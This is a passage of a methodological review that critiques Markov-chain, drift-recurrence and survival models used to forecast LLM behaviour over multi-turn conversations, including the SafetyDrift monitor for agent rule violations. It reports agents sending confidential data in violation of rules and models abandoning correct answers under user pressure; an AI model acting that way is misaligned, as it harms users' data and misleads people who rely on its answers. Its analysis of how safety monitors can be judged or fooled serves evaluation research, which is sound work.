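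Simhi and colleagues do not forecast later turns. In an appendix, they raise each second eigenvalue to successive powers and find that most of the chains would be within 0.01 of their stationary distribution after ten turns, with SORRY-Bench the slowest. They calculate this from the fitted matrices and do not compare it with the labels at turn ten. The SORRY-Bench chain has a trace of 1.57, which implies a correlation of 0.32 between labels two turns apart and 0.06 between labels five turns apart. The recorded conversations are long enough to check both numbers without running a model again.

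### Forecasting accuracy on new questions

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used a Markov chain to forecast accuracy on held-out questions. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and then repeated the same follow-up nine times: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The chain's two states were a correct and an incorrect answer. They estimated the probabilities of switching between these states from 80% of the questions. They then applied the resulting transition matrix repeatedly to the first-turn accuracy on the other 20% to forecast accuracy up to turn ten.

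With the prompt "Think again" on about 3,000 MathQA mathematics questions, the chain's forecast of accuracy at turn ten missed by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. He and colleagues reported no null model, but two are easy to construct. The first assumes that accuracy stays at its starting value. The chain clearly beats it for Gemini, whose accuracy fell by about ten points. The second copies the turn-ten accuracy of the training questions and contains no dynamics. With 2,388 training questions and 597 test questions, it would typically miss by about 2 points because of sampling error. One of the chain's errors is smaller than that and the other is larger, so they give no reason to prefer the chain to copying.

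He and colleagues also scored the forecasts with the log score, where lower is better. For GPT-4.1-nano under "Think again", the average was 0.57. Accuracy in that condition moved between 25% and 30%, so a forecaster who gave every answer the same chance of being correct would score between 0.56 and 0.61. The chain therefore predicted individual answers little or no better than a constant forecast, even though it tracked overall accuracy closely. Under "Are you sure?", the chain's score for the same model was 0.19, far better than any constant forecast would get. A score this low is possible when a model rarely changes its answer, because the previous label then predicts the next one very well.

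The conversations all start from an unchallenged first answer, and accuracy then drifts, so the stationary accuracy is a real forecast here. He and colleagues propose it as a measure of robustness. The boldest forecast is for Gemini under "Are you sure?". Accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the chain predicts a long-run level of 25.8%.

If Gemini's accuracy had fallen smoothly to 36.4% at turn ten, the gap between it and the predicted long-run level of 25.8% would have shrunk by about 4% per turn. At that rate, accuracy would come within one percentage point of the predicted level after roughly 64 follow-ups, but He and colleagues stopped after nine. Their data don't contradict the prediction. However, Gemini might plausibly never abandon its answers to some easy questions, in which case accuracy would level off well above 25.8%. Running the same questions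 for another 60 turns would settle whether it does.

### Agreement between two copies of a model

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, applies the same mathematics to debates. Two copies of one model, given opposing personas, discussed a choice between two options for ten rounds. The study used three open models and five sets of scenarios, and kept only the conversations that began in disagreement. The Markov chain's two states were agreement and disagreement.

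With a for the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees in the next round and b for the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees, the chain gives the share of pairs in agreement at round t as

p(t) = b/(a + b) · (1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ).

They estimated a and b from the 70% of conversations set aside for training and compared the resulting curve with the observed shares of agreement. The mean error was 7.06 percentage points. A second-order chain, which also uses the round before last, reduced the error to 6.26 points. Predicting a constant share of agreement gave an error of 12.22 points.

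The constant is a weak baseline here. The researchers selected the conversations in a way that forces the observed curve to start at zero. A flat line has to miss that start, so any rising curve would have an advantage over it. The natural baseline is again the share of training conversations in agreement at each round, used directly as the prediction without fitting a model. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues did not report its error.

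The chain also assumes that every disagreeing pair has the same chance of settling in the next round, however long the dispute has lasted. The results for Google's Gemma model are hard to reconcile with this assumption. About 61% of its conversations that started in disagreement also ended in it. When the researchers grouped conversations by a measure of agreement taken from the model's activations, most of the cases that split into two groups were Gemma's, with one group moving towards agreement and the other staying near its starting point. If some pairs are willing to settle and others aren't, a single chain will forecast too little agreement in the early rounds and too much in the late ones. This is the same problem as with weapons and medicines, except that the pairs differ in stubbornness rather than topic. Ten rounds may be too few to reveal the problem, which strongly affects the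 formula's long-run value, b/(a + b).

### SafetyDrift and the base rate of the task

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, used a Markov chain to give early warning of rule-breaking by agents. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and computing tasks, most about nine times. This produced 357 traces (records of an agent's successive actions), averaging 8.3 steps.

After every step, fixed rules place the agent at one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. An agent that reads confidential customer records and then sends an email reaches the violated level.

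They first tested how well chains of different order predict the next level.

| Past steps used | Correct next level | Mean log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | 0.631 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 0.546 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.494 |

The first figure is no better than carrying the last value forward would achieve. In the fitted first-order matrix, the most likely next level is always the present one, with probabilities of 0.54 for safe, 0.74 for mild, 0.81 for elevated and 0.93 for critical, so the chain makes the same guesses as that null model, as the refusal chain does. The second- and third-order chains improve on the null model, but they do so by using earlier turns that a first-order chain ignores. A chi-squared test also rejected the first-order assumption. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the first-order chain because it is faster, and reported that a second-order version of their monitor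 gave identical detection results.

The monitor uses a separate matrix for each of four task categories. At each step it looks up the probability that the agent will reach "violated" within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. On 72 held-out traces, it caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe traces. For comparison, a keyword filter caught 44.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 55.9% of the safe traces. A language model judging one step at a time caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces. Showing the judge the last three actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

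None of these alternatives used the task category's violation rate, which varies greatly between categories. The last two columns below show what a proportional fifth of the traces would contain, rounded to match the actual test set of 38 violating and 34 safe traces.

| Task category | All traces | Violations | Violating traces in test set | Safe traces in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
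| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

A rule that flags every trace in the first two categories and ignores the agent's behaviour gets exactly the same figures as the monitor. It catches 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flags 4 of the 34 safe traces (11.8%).

The match doesn't prove that the monitor flagged those exact traces, since other combinations could also add up to 36 and 4. But the headline result gives no evidence that the chain adds anything to knowing the category. The warning time doesn't either, because the category rule can flag a run before its first step. To add something, the chain would have to separate the safe data-handling runs from the violating ones, and four safe runs are too few to show that with any confidence.

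The labels contribute to the extreme base rates. They come from rules based on which tools the agent used, not on the content of its emails, so an agent that removed all private details before sending a summary still counts as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks, many of which ask the agent to read something and then send something.

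Pooling the categories also produces an odd ranking, in which an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this partly to the mild level occurring mostly in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Using one matrix for several kinds of task fails the lumpability condition in the same way as using one label for firm and hesitant refusals does.

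### Why every agent "eventually" breaks the rules

SafetyDrift claims that an unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety with probability 1 from any starting level. This follows from how Dhodapkar and Pishori defined the states. The two running maxima can never fall, and no step in the fitted matrix leads to a lower risk level. Every level below "violated" has some estimated chance of moving up, and "violated" is the only level the chain cannot leave, so the chain must eventually end there.

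Real agents also finish their tasks, but the chain has no state for finishing. Adding one lowers the probability of an eventual violation below 1. If an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, as in the fitted matrix, and a 12% chance of finishing, roughly what an average length of 8.3 steps implies, the chance that it ever commits a violation is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.12), or 37%. In the recorded traces, only 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and code debugging ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that agents complete their tasks, and they recommend probabilities over a limited number of steps for practical use. Data from finite runs can contradict those forecasts, but not the prediction that a violation eventually occurs with probability 1.

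The split into training and test traces balanced the task categories and the share of violations, but it assigned individual runs, not whole tasks, to each set. With about nine runs per task, nearly every task in the test set will also have runs in the training set. The result therefore applies to new attempts at tasks already seen in training. An operator who wants to monitor a new kind of task needs a test that withholds entire tasks from training, preferably an entire category.

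In a small extra experiment, Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, was run 19 times on the same scenarios. Its chance of going directly from "mild" to "violated" was 11.6% per step, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet. For both models, every run of the research and communication tasks ended in a violation. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts across models, but one would also expect it if the tasks determined most of the outcomes.

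### TraceToChain and simulated agents

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a procedure that turns agent traces into a chain with two final states, success and failure. It describes each step by a few features, such as the type of tool or an error code, and groups similar steps into states. It then counts the transitions and calculates the probability that the agent has succeeded by step d, for any d. Including success as a final state avoids SafetyDrift's problem, since a run can now end well. (Time-to-failure models, which come up in connection with how fast behaviour changes, answer related questions without a transition matrix.)

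The procedure also includes checks that can reject the chain. One compares the predicted and observed times to success with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The other compares a first-order with a second-order chain by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. A second-order chain always fits the data it was estimated from at least as well, so the criterion charges it for its extra parameters:

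ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains (the logarithms of the probability each gives to the data) and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative result favours the second-order chain.

The two checks disagreed on 15 collections of traces simulated from a second-order chain. The test on success times accepted the first-order chain every time, while AIC rejected it every time, with values between −1,540 and −1,310. A fitted chain can thus reproduce how long agents take to succeed while being wrong about how one step leads to the next. This may not matter for forecasting success times alone, but it matters for predicting the effect of changing one step, for instance by adding a backup tool, because that prediction depends on the transitions between steps, which the success-time test doesn't examine.

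The main held-out test uses simulated traces for seven agent frameworks. A computer generated the traces from a known absorbing Markov chain and added noise to the features, so the Markov assumption was true by construction. For each framework, the procedure fitted a chain to 200 traces and forecast the success curve of another 200. The largest gap between forecast and observation, over all horizons up to 50 steps, had a median of 0.048 across frameworks and was 0.053 in the worst case.

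That makes it a sound test of the software. The procedure did well both at recovering the states from noisy features and at estimating the probabilities from a limited sample. Two samples of 200 runs from the same process can easily differ by 0.05 in the share that has succeeded by a given step, so the errors are about as small as sampling variation allows. Using the success curve from the first 200 traces as the prediction would have been about as accurate, though it couldn't extend beyond the observed horizon.

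*Measuring the Unmeasurable* labels its results with the names of real agent designs, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but the results come from simulated chains that imitate only the types of state in a published study of agent failures. Its success curves for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, also come from made-up transition probabilities. The procedure has not been tested on real traces from either benchmark because it first needs a stable way of describing each step.

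## Equilibrium levels and restoring forces

When a study tracks a number instead of a label, the level at which the number settles corresponds to a long-run share. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that context drift, the gradual departure of a model's replies from its original goal, stays bounded. On their account, a restoring force pulls drift back towards an equilibrium level, where the expected change per turn is zero, and reminding the model of its goal lowers that level.

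### Distance from GPT-4.1

Their drift measure compares a test model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stands in for a model that never loses sight of the goal. Both models receive the same conversation so far and assign probabilities to the next token. The drift D at each turn is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

D = Σ q(y)·ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where q(y) is the probability the test model gives to token y, p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. In words, D is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over the tokens the test model would write. Models that agree exactly score 0. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and GPT-4.1 gives them 0.5 each, D is 0.37. The measure has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when the test model favours tokens that GPT-4.1 considers almost impossible.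 A few odd tokens can therefore change the score of a whole turn.

Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the synthetic task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user also asked, more insistently each time, for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. Each run lasted eight turns. In the reminder condition, the user restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

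The other task came from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The test model played a customer with a fixed goal and profile, such as a traveller who must not reveal a date of birth. The service agent's replies were the same for every model. The test model received reminders of its goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 model also graded the customer's replies from 1 to 5. The test models for both tasks were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B.

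### The recurrence and its bound

The proposed model of drift is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise that never exceeds some size ε, and δ, which is zero or positive, is the effect of a reminder. From this Dongre and colleagues derive a bound on the distance from the equilibrium level D*,

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

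The derivation assumes that λ is below 1, so the influence of the starting point shrinks every turn. But this is the claim in dispute, and the stated conditions, that g is monotone (always rising or always falling) and the noise is limited, don't guarantee it. For example, the function g(D) = 0.5·(D − 10) is monotone, but it pushes every conversation away from 10 by a larger amount each turn.

The bound also fails for strong reminders. If δ̄ is larger than ε, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the upper bound on a distance becomes negative. Yet Dongre and colleagues single out this case as the one in which reminders lower the equilibrium. In a linear version of their model, a constant reminder would lower D* itself by δ̄/(1 − λ) and would not change the noise term.

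To test the model, they regressed each change in drift on its current level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise.

This is the one-variable map from the start of the report, with c = a and s = 1 + b. They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force because high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. They estimate the equilibrium level as −a/b.

### What independent noise would give

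Suppose that drift at turn t is D(t) = m + e(t), where m is a fixed average and the errors e(t) are independent with variance v. In this model, nothing pulls a high value down.

The change from one turn to the next is e(t+1) − e(t), which has variance 2v. Its covariance with D(t) is −v, because e(t) appears in both with opposite signs. The regression therefore gives

- a slope of −v/v = −1,
- a correlation of −v/√(v·2v) = −1/√2, or about −0.71,
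- an R² (the share of the variance in the changes that the line accounts for) of one half,
- an intercept of m, so that −a/b is m.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) gives the same −1/√2 and describes its effect on trials of blood-pressure drugs. Many trials reported that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but this pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* (Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.67 between the first number and the change in 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers. This correlation is again regression to the mean, in a regression that has the current value on both sides.

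The table sets the published fits beside this null model. (The rank correlation for independent noise assumes that the noise is normally distributed.)

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | R² | Rank correlation | Fitted level −a/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | – | −1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | the average |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.494 | −0.321 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | 0.626 | −0.893 | 0.6 |
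| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | 0.494 | −0.750 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | 0.278 | −0.536 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | 0.723 | −0.893 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | 0.538 | −0.821 | 17.6 |

The six fits have an average R² of 0.53 and an average rank correlation of −0.70, almost exactly what independent noise would give. Dongre and colleagues say the rank correlations are below −0.7 and support a restoring force, but two of the six are weaker than −0.7.

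The GPT-4.1 rows are the most informative because GPT-4.1 is both the test model and the reference. A model cannot drift from itself, so any divergence in these rows must come from the measurement. The paper describes this self-divergence as negligible, at under 0.05, but its own regression puts the level at 1.8 without reminders. Whichever figure is correct, the procedure produces a "restoring force" with a slope of −0.957 in a series that has no drift.

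A real, gradual restoring force would give a shallower slope and a lower R² in this regression. For a linear map that has settled around its fixed point, the slope is s − 1 and R² is (1 − s)/2, where s is the fraction of any gap that survives each turn. In the hostility map used earlier, s is 0.8, so the slope would be only −0.2 and R² would be 0.1. A steep slope and a high R² therefore indicate that little carries over from one turn to the next.

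A slope of −1 can be read as the strongest restoring force possible, one that closes the entire gap in a single turn, or as the absence of any connection between turns. A series of undisturbed conversations can't distinguish the two. In both cases the forecast for the next value is the average, whatever the present value is, so the dynamical model does no better than the simplest null model.

Drift can also stay near one level because the incoming messages keep it there. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured a different quantity, the position of a model's internal activations on a scale from its usual assistant persona to very different characters. In conversations with simulated users, the content of the latest user message predicted the position of the reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the model's previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). The study concludes that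 the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. A stable level in such data may therefore reflect a user who keeps asking for similar things, although this does not rule out carry-over, since the messages themselves partly depend on the earlier conversation.

### Seven points per line

Each regression seems to have been fitted to only seven data points, one for each change between turns in a single eight-turn series. That series may be an average over several conversations. A rank correlation for seven pairs of numbers without ties must be a multiple of 1/28, and all six published values fit this pattern (−9/28, −25/28, −21/28, −15/28, −25/28 and −23/28).

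With so few points, independent noise gives slopes that scatter around −1 with a standard error of roughly 0.4. Five of the six published slopes are within about one standard error of −1. Dongre and colleagues resampled their conversations and found that the slopes stayed negative, but the null model also predicts negative slopes. Even a series that wandered without limit would usually give a negative slope over eight turns, since its highest value can only be followed by a lower one and its lowest by a higher one.

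The fitted equilibrium level is nearly as uninformative. At a slope of exactly −1, it equals the average drift over turns 2 to 8. At any other negative slope, it equals the average over turns 1 to 7 plus a correction,

−a/b = average + (D(8) − D(1))/(7·|b|),

which is small unless the series ends far from where it began. An equilibrium close to the observed average is therefore no more of a test than the long-run share of refusals in a chain built by counting transitions.

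### A slope that implies growing swings

The remaining slope, −2.444 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, contradicts the equilibrium account if taken literally. Each turn would multiply the gap from the fitted equilibrium of 17.6 by 1 + b = −1.444. A conversation that starts one unit above equilibrium would be 1.4 below it after one turn, 2.1 above it after two, and 27 below it after nine. The divergence would then be about −10, but KL divergence can't be negative.

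Because s = 1 + b, the fixed point attracts only if the slope b is between −2 and 0, so a negative slope alone is not enough. Without reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B is within this range, but drift would cross to the other side of its equilibrium level each turn, ending up 43% as far from it as before.

The conversations almost certainly did not behave this way. If the line does come from a single eight-turn series, the published slope and R² together imply that drift over turns 2 to 8 had 2.7 times the standard deviation of drift over turns 1 to 7. These two sets share six of their seven values, so drift at turn 8 must differ from the average of turns 2 to 7 by at least seven times the standard deviation for turns 1 to 7. Dongre and colleagues report that all models changed their behaviour at turn 8, when the conflicting instructions became impossible to reconcile. One unusual final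 turn, caused by what the user wrote, is enough to produce the extreme slope. Llama 3.1 70B with reminders shows a milder version of the same pattern, which also explains why its R² is only 0.278.

### Predicted and fitted effects of reminders

Reminders are the only intervention in the study, and so its best chance of a real prediction. The framework says that they lower drift. On τ-bench they did:

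| Model | KL, no reminders | KL, reminders | Change | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The judge's scores make it likely that the improvement is real. (Another table in the paper gives divergences more than ten times lower and reductions of 16 to 42%, which don't match these averages.) But the recurrence subtracts a δ that can't be negative, so the direction of the effect is an assumption of the model. Anyone who thinks language models respond to instructions would predict the same direction without an equation. A forecast of the effect's size would have been informative, but Dongre and colleagues did not make one.

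The fitted equilibria changed less consistently than the averages. With reminders, the equilibrium level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper still describes the shift as consistently downward.

The fitted slopes could have provided a sharper test. For Llama 3.1 70B, 1 + b is about −0.05, so a single reminder should have almost no effect one turn later. One could estimate δ from the drop at turn 4 of a τ-bench run, then use the model to forecast turns 5 and 6 and the next drop at turn 7. The curves show an immediate drop for most models, and in some cases drift resumed afterwards. The same data could show whether it resumed as fast as a slope near −1 requires.

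*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the reminders for language models that played students with ADHD, and tested them in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. A two-sentence reminder reduced the rate of drift by 22 to 27%, and repeating the full description of the student reduced it by 35 to 38%. Instructions that a second model wrote to correct specific behaviours reduced it by 87%. The framework of Dongre and colleagues does not predict these large differences and would be consistent with any set of reductions, because it has no rule that connects the content of a reminder to δ.

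Dongre and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, saying that the model does not fully describe all language models or settings and presenting it as a "conceptual and mathematical lens". At least for short conversations, their data do support a modest point against the common belief that drift always accumulates, since divergence on τ-bench stayed within a fairly narrow band and sometimes fell. However, they also write that their experiments validate theoretical predictions, and experiments can't validate a model that fits every outcome.

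Other researchers have already used the framework to interpret their results. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the judgments by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was the same after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit notes that this flat curve fits the equilibrium account, but a curve that rose for 30 turns and then levelled off would also have fitted it.

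### Pushing a conversation off its level

A direct test would disturb a conversation and time its return. An experimenter copies a transcript at turn 10 and, in one copy, replaces the model's last reply with one that is far from its usual level. Both copies then receive the same later messages. After many rollouts of each, the experimenter records the average gap G(k) between the two versions k turns after the push. If a linear restoring force with carry-over s is at work, then

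G(k) = sᵏ·G(0),

and, for s between 0 and 1, the gap halves every

h = ln 2 / (−ln s) = ln 2 / (−ln(1 + b)) turns.

For the hostility map, with s = 0.8, the half-life of a push is 3.1 turns. The slope fitted to GPT-4.1 without reminders implies a half-life of 0.2 turns, so only 4% of a push should remain at the next turn. This is a forecast because the slope is fitted to undisturbed conversations, while the gap is measured in disturbed ones. In a linear model, large and small pushes must also have the same half-life, and conversations must settle at the same final level whether they start above or below it.

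Measuring the lasting effect of a push requires an unpushed copy for comparison. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted text into loops in which a model repeatedly continued its own output for 30 steps. Even without an insertion, about 35% of paired runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of text because of random sampling. Without unpushed copies, these differences would have been counted as lasting effects of the push.

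*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the required experiment, though it measures social behaviours such as validation and acceptance of the user's framing instead of KL divergence. A simulated user made increasingly personal disclosures until turn 7, then returned to everyday matters for four turns. In the control conversations, the user discussed only everyday matters. Across four models, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from the control at turn 7, and 30 of them still differed four turns later. The median difference had shrunk to 58% of its size at turn 7. If the decline is exponential, the carry-over is 0.87 per turn and the half-life is about five turns.

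That is much slower than Dongre and colleagues' slopes imply, though the behaviours and models differ. The true decline may be even slower. Kwok and colleagues followed only the differences that were clearly detectable at turn 7, so part of the measured decline is probably regression to the mean. Four turns are also too few to tell whether the gap would close completely or level off above zero.

The effect of a push may well level off above zero, because the push usually stays in the transcript. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. A user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer and then withdrew the argument, and the study compared each answer with the model's answer in a clean conversation. After an explicit request to ignore the earlier pressure, Mistral 7B still gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more probability than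 in the clean conversation on one set, and 25 points more on the other. Retractions, stronger instructions and self-checking restored clean behaviour in only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the argument restored it in all 14, as expected, since deletion recreates a clean conversation. The study did not follow the answers over further turns after the withdrawal, so a half-life can't be calculated. However, a force that pulled every conversation back to one fixed level would have to overcome these remaining effects.

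Conversations do return when the disturbance disappears from the text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) periodically added unrelated passages to the prompts of several interacting models over 200 rounds, without storing the passages in the models' memory. The conversations moved away briefly, then went back to their earlier narrow range of topics. Kaplanski compared loops that kept only their latest 12,000 characters with loops that kept everything. After an insertion of 400 tokens, about 36% of the loops with limited history were outside their original cluster at the last step, compared with about half of those with full history. Part of what looks like a restoring force may therefore be the loss of old text, so a test of whether conversations return has to specify whether the disturbance remains in the context window.

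Existing recordings can also yield a better slope if researchers measure the noise separately. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction by the statistician Blomqvist,

corrected slope = (b + k)/(1 − k),

where k is the share of the variance in D that comes from measurement error. If half of the variance is error and the observed slope is −0.6, the corrected slope is −0.2, and the half-life rises from 0.8 turns to 3.1. For conversations, an estimate of k could come from sampling several replies to the same transcript and measuring the divergence of each.

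## How fast behaviour changes and when it fails

Some changes in behaviour are gradual, and a rate per turn describes them well. Others are single events, such as the first time a model abandons a correct answer. Statisticians use survival analysis to forecast when such events will happen. It is best known from medicine, where the event is often a patient's death.

### Hazards and censoring

The hazard h(t) is the probability that a conversation fails at turn t, given that it has not failed before. The share of conversations that are still intact after turn t is

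S(t) = (1 − h(1))·(1 − h(2))· … ·(1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is 10% at every turn, 43% of conversations survive eight turns. A constant hazard is equivalent to a two-state Markov chain in which conversations never leave the failed state.

A conversation that has not failed when the recording stops is censored, meaning that the researcher knows it lasted at least that long but not when it would have failed. Leaving such conversations out badly underestimates the time to failure. In the example, conversations that fail within eight turns do so at turn 4 on average, while the average over all conversations is turn 10. Dividing the number of failures by the number of turns at risk avoids this problem. Out of 100 conversations, about 57 fail in 570 turns at risk, which gives the correct hazard of 10%.

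Counting censored conversations as if they failed at the last turn also distorts the average. *SPINE* (2026) tests how long models hold to a correct claim when a user keeps pressing them to give it up. It runs for up to 25 turns and reports a mean collapse turn, counting every model that holds out as 25. With a hazard of 10% per turn, this gives 9.3 turns, close to the true average of 10, but with a hazard of 2% it gives 19.8 when the true average is 50. The mean therefore summarises the first 25 turns fairly but does not predict when a robust model will give in.

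Two kinds of regression relate the time of failure to features of the conversation. In a proportional hazards model, usually called a Cox model, a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. In an accelerated failure time (AFT) model, a feature stretches or compresses the time to failure. If rude users have an acceleration factor of one half, the share of their conversations that have not yet failed drops to any given level in half as many turns. An AFT model assumes a particular curve, whereas a Cox model does not assume a basic shape for the hazard.

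### Forecasting the first wrong answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) fitted both kinds of model to 36,951 turns from nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the language model answered correctly. Up to eight follow-ups then challenged the answer, using fixed templates such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one by round 8 were censored.

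The predictors included which model was used, the subject and difficulty of the question, and three measures of "semantic drift", which compare the meaning of each user message with the previous message or the conversation so far. The drift measures track changes in what the user writes more than changes in the model's behaviour.

Li and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best AFT models had a concordance index of 0.874, meaning that when two conversations failed at different times, the model ranked them correctly about 87% of the time. A random ranking scores 0.5. They evaluated the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). The lowest average over the eight rounds was 0.175, for an AFT model, while the better Cox model averaged 0.343.

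| Forecast | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Cox model | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| AFT model with the best average | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.027 | 0.175 |
| Log-normal AFT model | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| A 50% chance for every conversation | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The null model in the last row beats every model in the study at round 4. The models therefore rank conversations well but give poor probabilities in the middle rounds.

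The near-perfect scores at round 8 are suspicious. Of the 140 test conversations that Li and colleagues used for a warning system, 52 survived all eight rounds. To score 0.000, the log-normal model would have to predict almost exactly which ones, although it did worse than a coin toss at round 4. More likely, the scoring treated censored conversations as finished at round 8, so a model could score perfectly by predicting that every conversation would end by then. If so, much of the AFT models' advantage over the Cox models comes from the scoring.

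The proportional hazards assumption failed for one of the main predictors, abrupt changes between user messages. These changes raised the hazard, but by different amounts at different stages of the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the larger one). Differences in drift effects between language models also violated the assumption (p = 0.003).

Li and colleagues' most surprising finding is that cumulative drift, the sum of all changes between messages so far, protects a conversation from failure. In the AFT models, which describe each conversation by summaries of its drift, this may be circular. The sum can only grow, so if the study stops counting at the first failure, conversations that last longer will have more drift. The Cox model, which avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, also showed a protective effect. However, in the study's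 own grouping, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed sooner, surviving a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group.

The warning system's results are more encouraging. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and it raised a false alarm in 19% of those that survived. For a simple threshold on drift, the figures were 62% and 32%. Li and colleagues did not compare the system with a rule based only on the model's identity and the question's difficulty. That comparison would show how much information from the conversation improves the warnings.

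These are all forecasts for new runs of the same kind. The same nine language models appear in the training and test data, and the regression has separate coefficients for each, so it can't make predictions for a tenth. No conversation went beyond eight follow-ups, so the forecasts are untested on longer ones.

### A falling hazard or a mixture

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested agents on a task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The study collected 84,540 runs from eight models and varied the agent's persona, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself first.

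They modelled the hazard with a logistic regression,

ln(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α(t) + the effects of the condition and the model,

where α(t) is a separate constant for each step. A child persona multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65 compared with an adult one, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. Seeing other agents made no detectable difference.

A constant hazard fails badly in this experiment. At the first step, 6.2% of agents claimed the reward. If that rate had continued, 72% would have claimed it by step 20, but only 17.6% did. After the first step, the average hazard was about 0.7% per step.

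Bogdanov and colleagues report no forecasts for held-out runs. Their equation has no α(21), so it can't forecast a longer run without a further assumption. It also gives every model the same time profile, shifted up or down, although the survival curves show three different profiles. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and some had a second peak late in the run. Forecasting when a new model will fail would first require identifying which profile that model follows.

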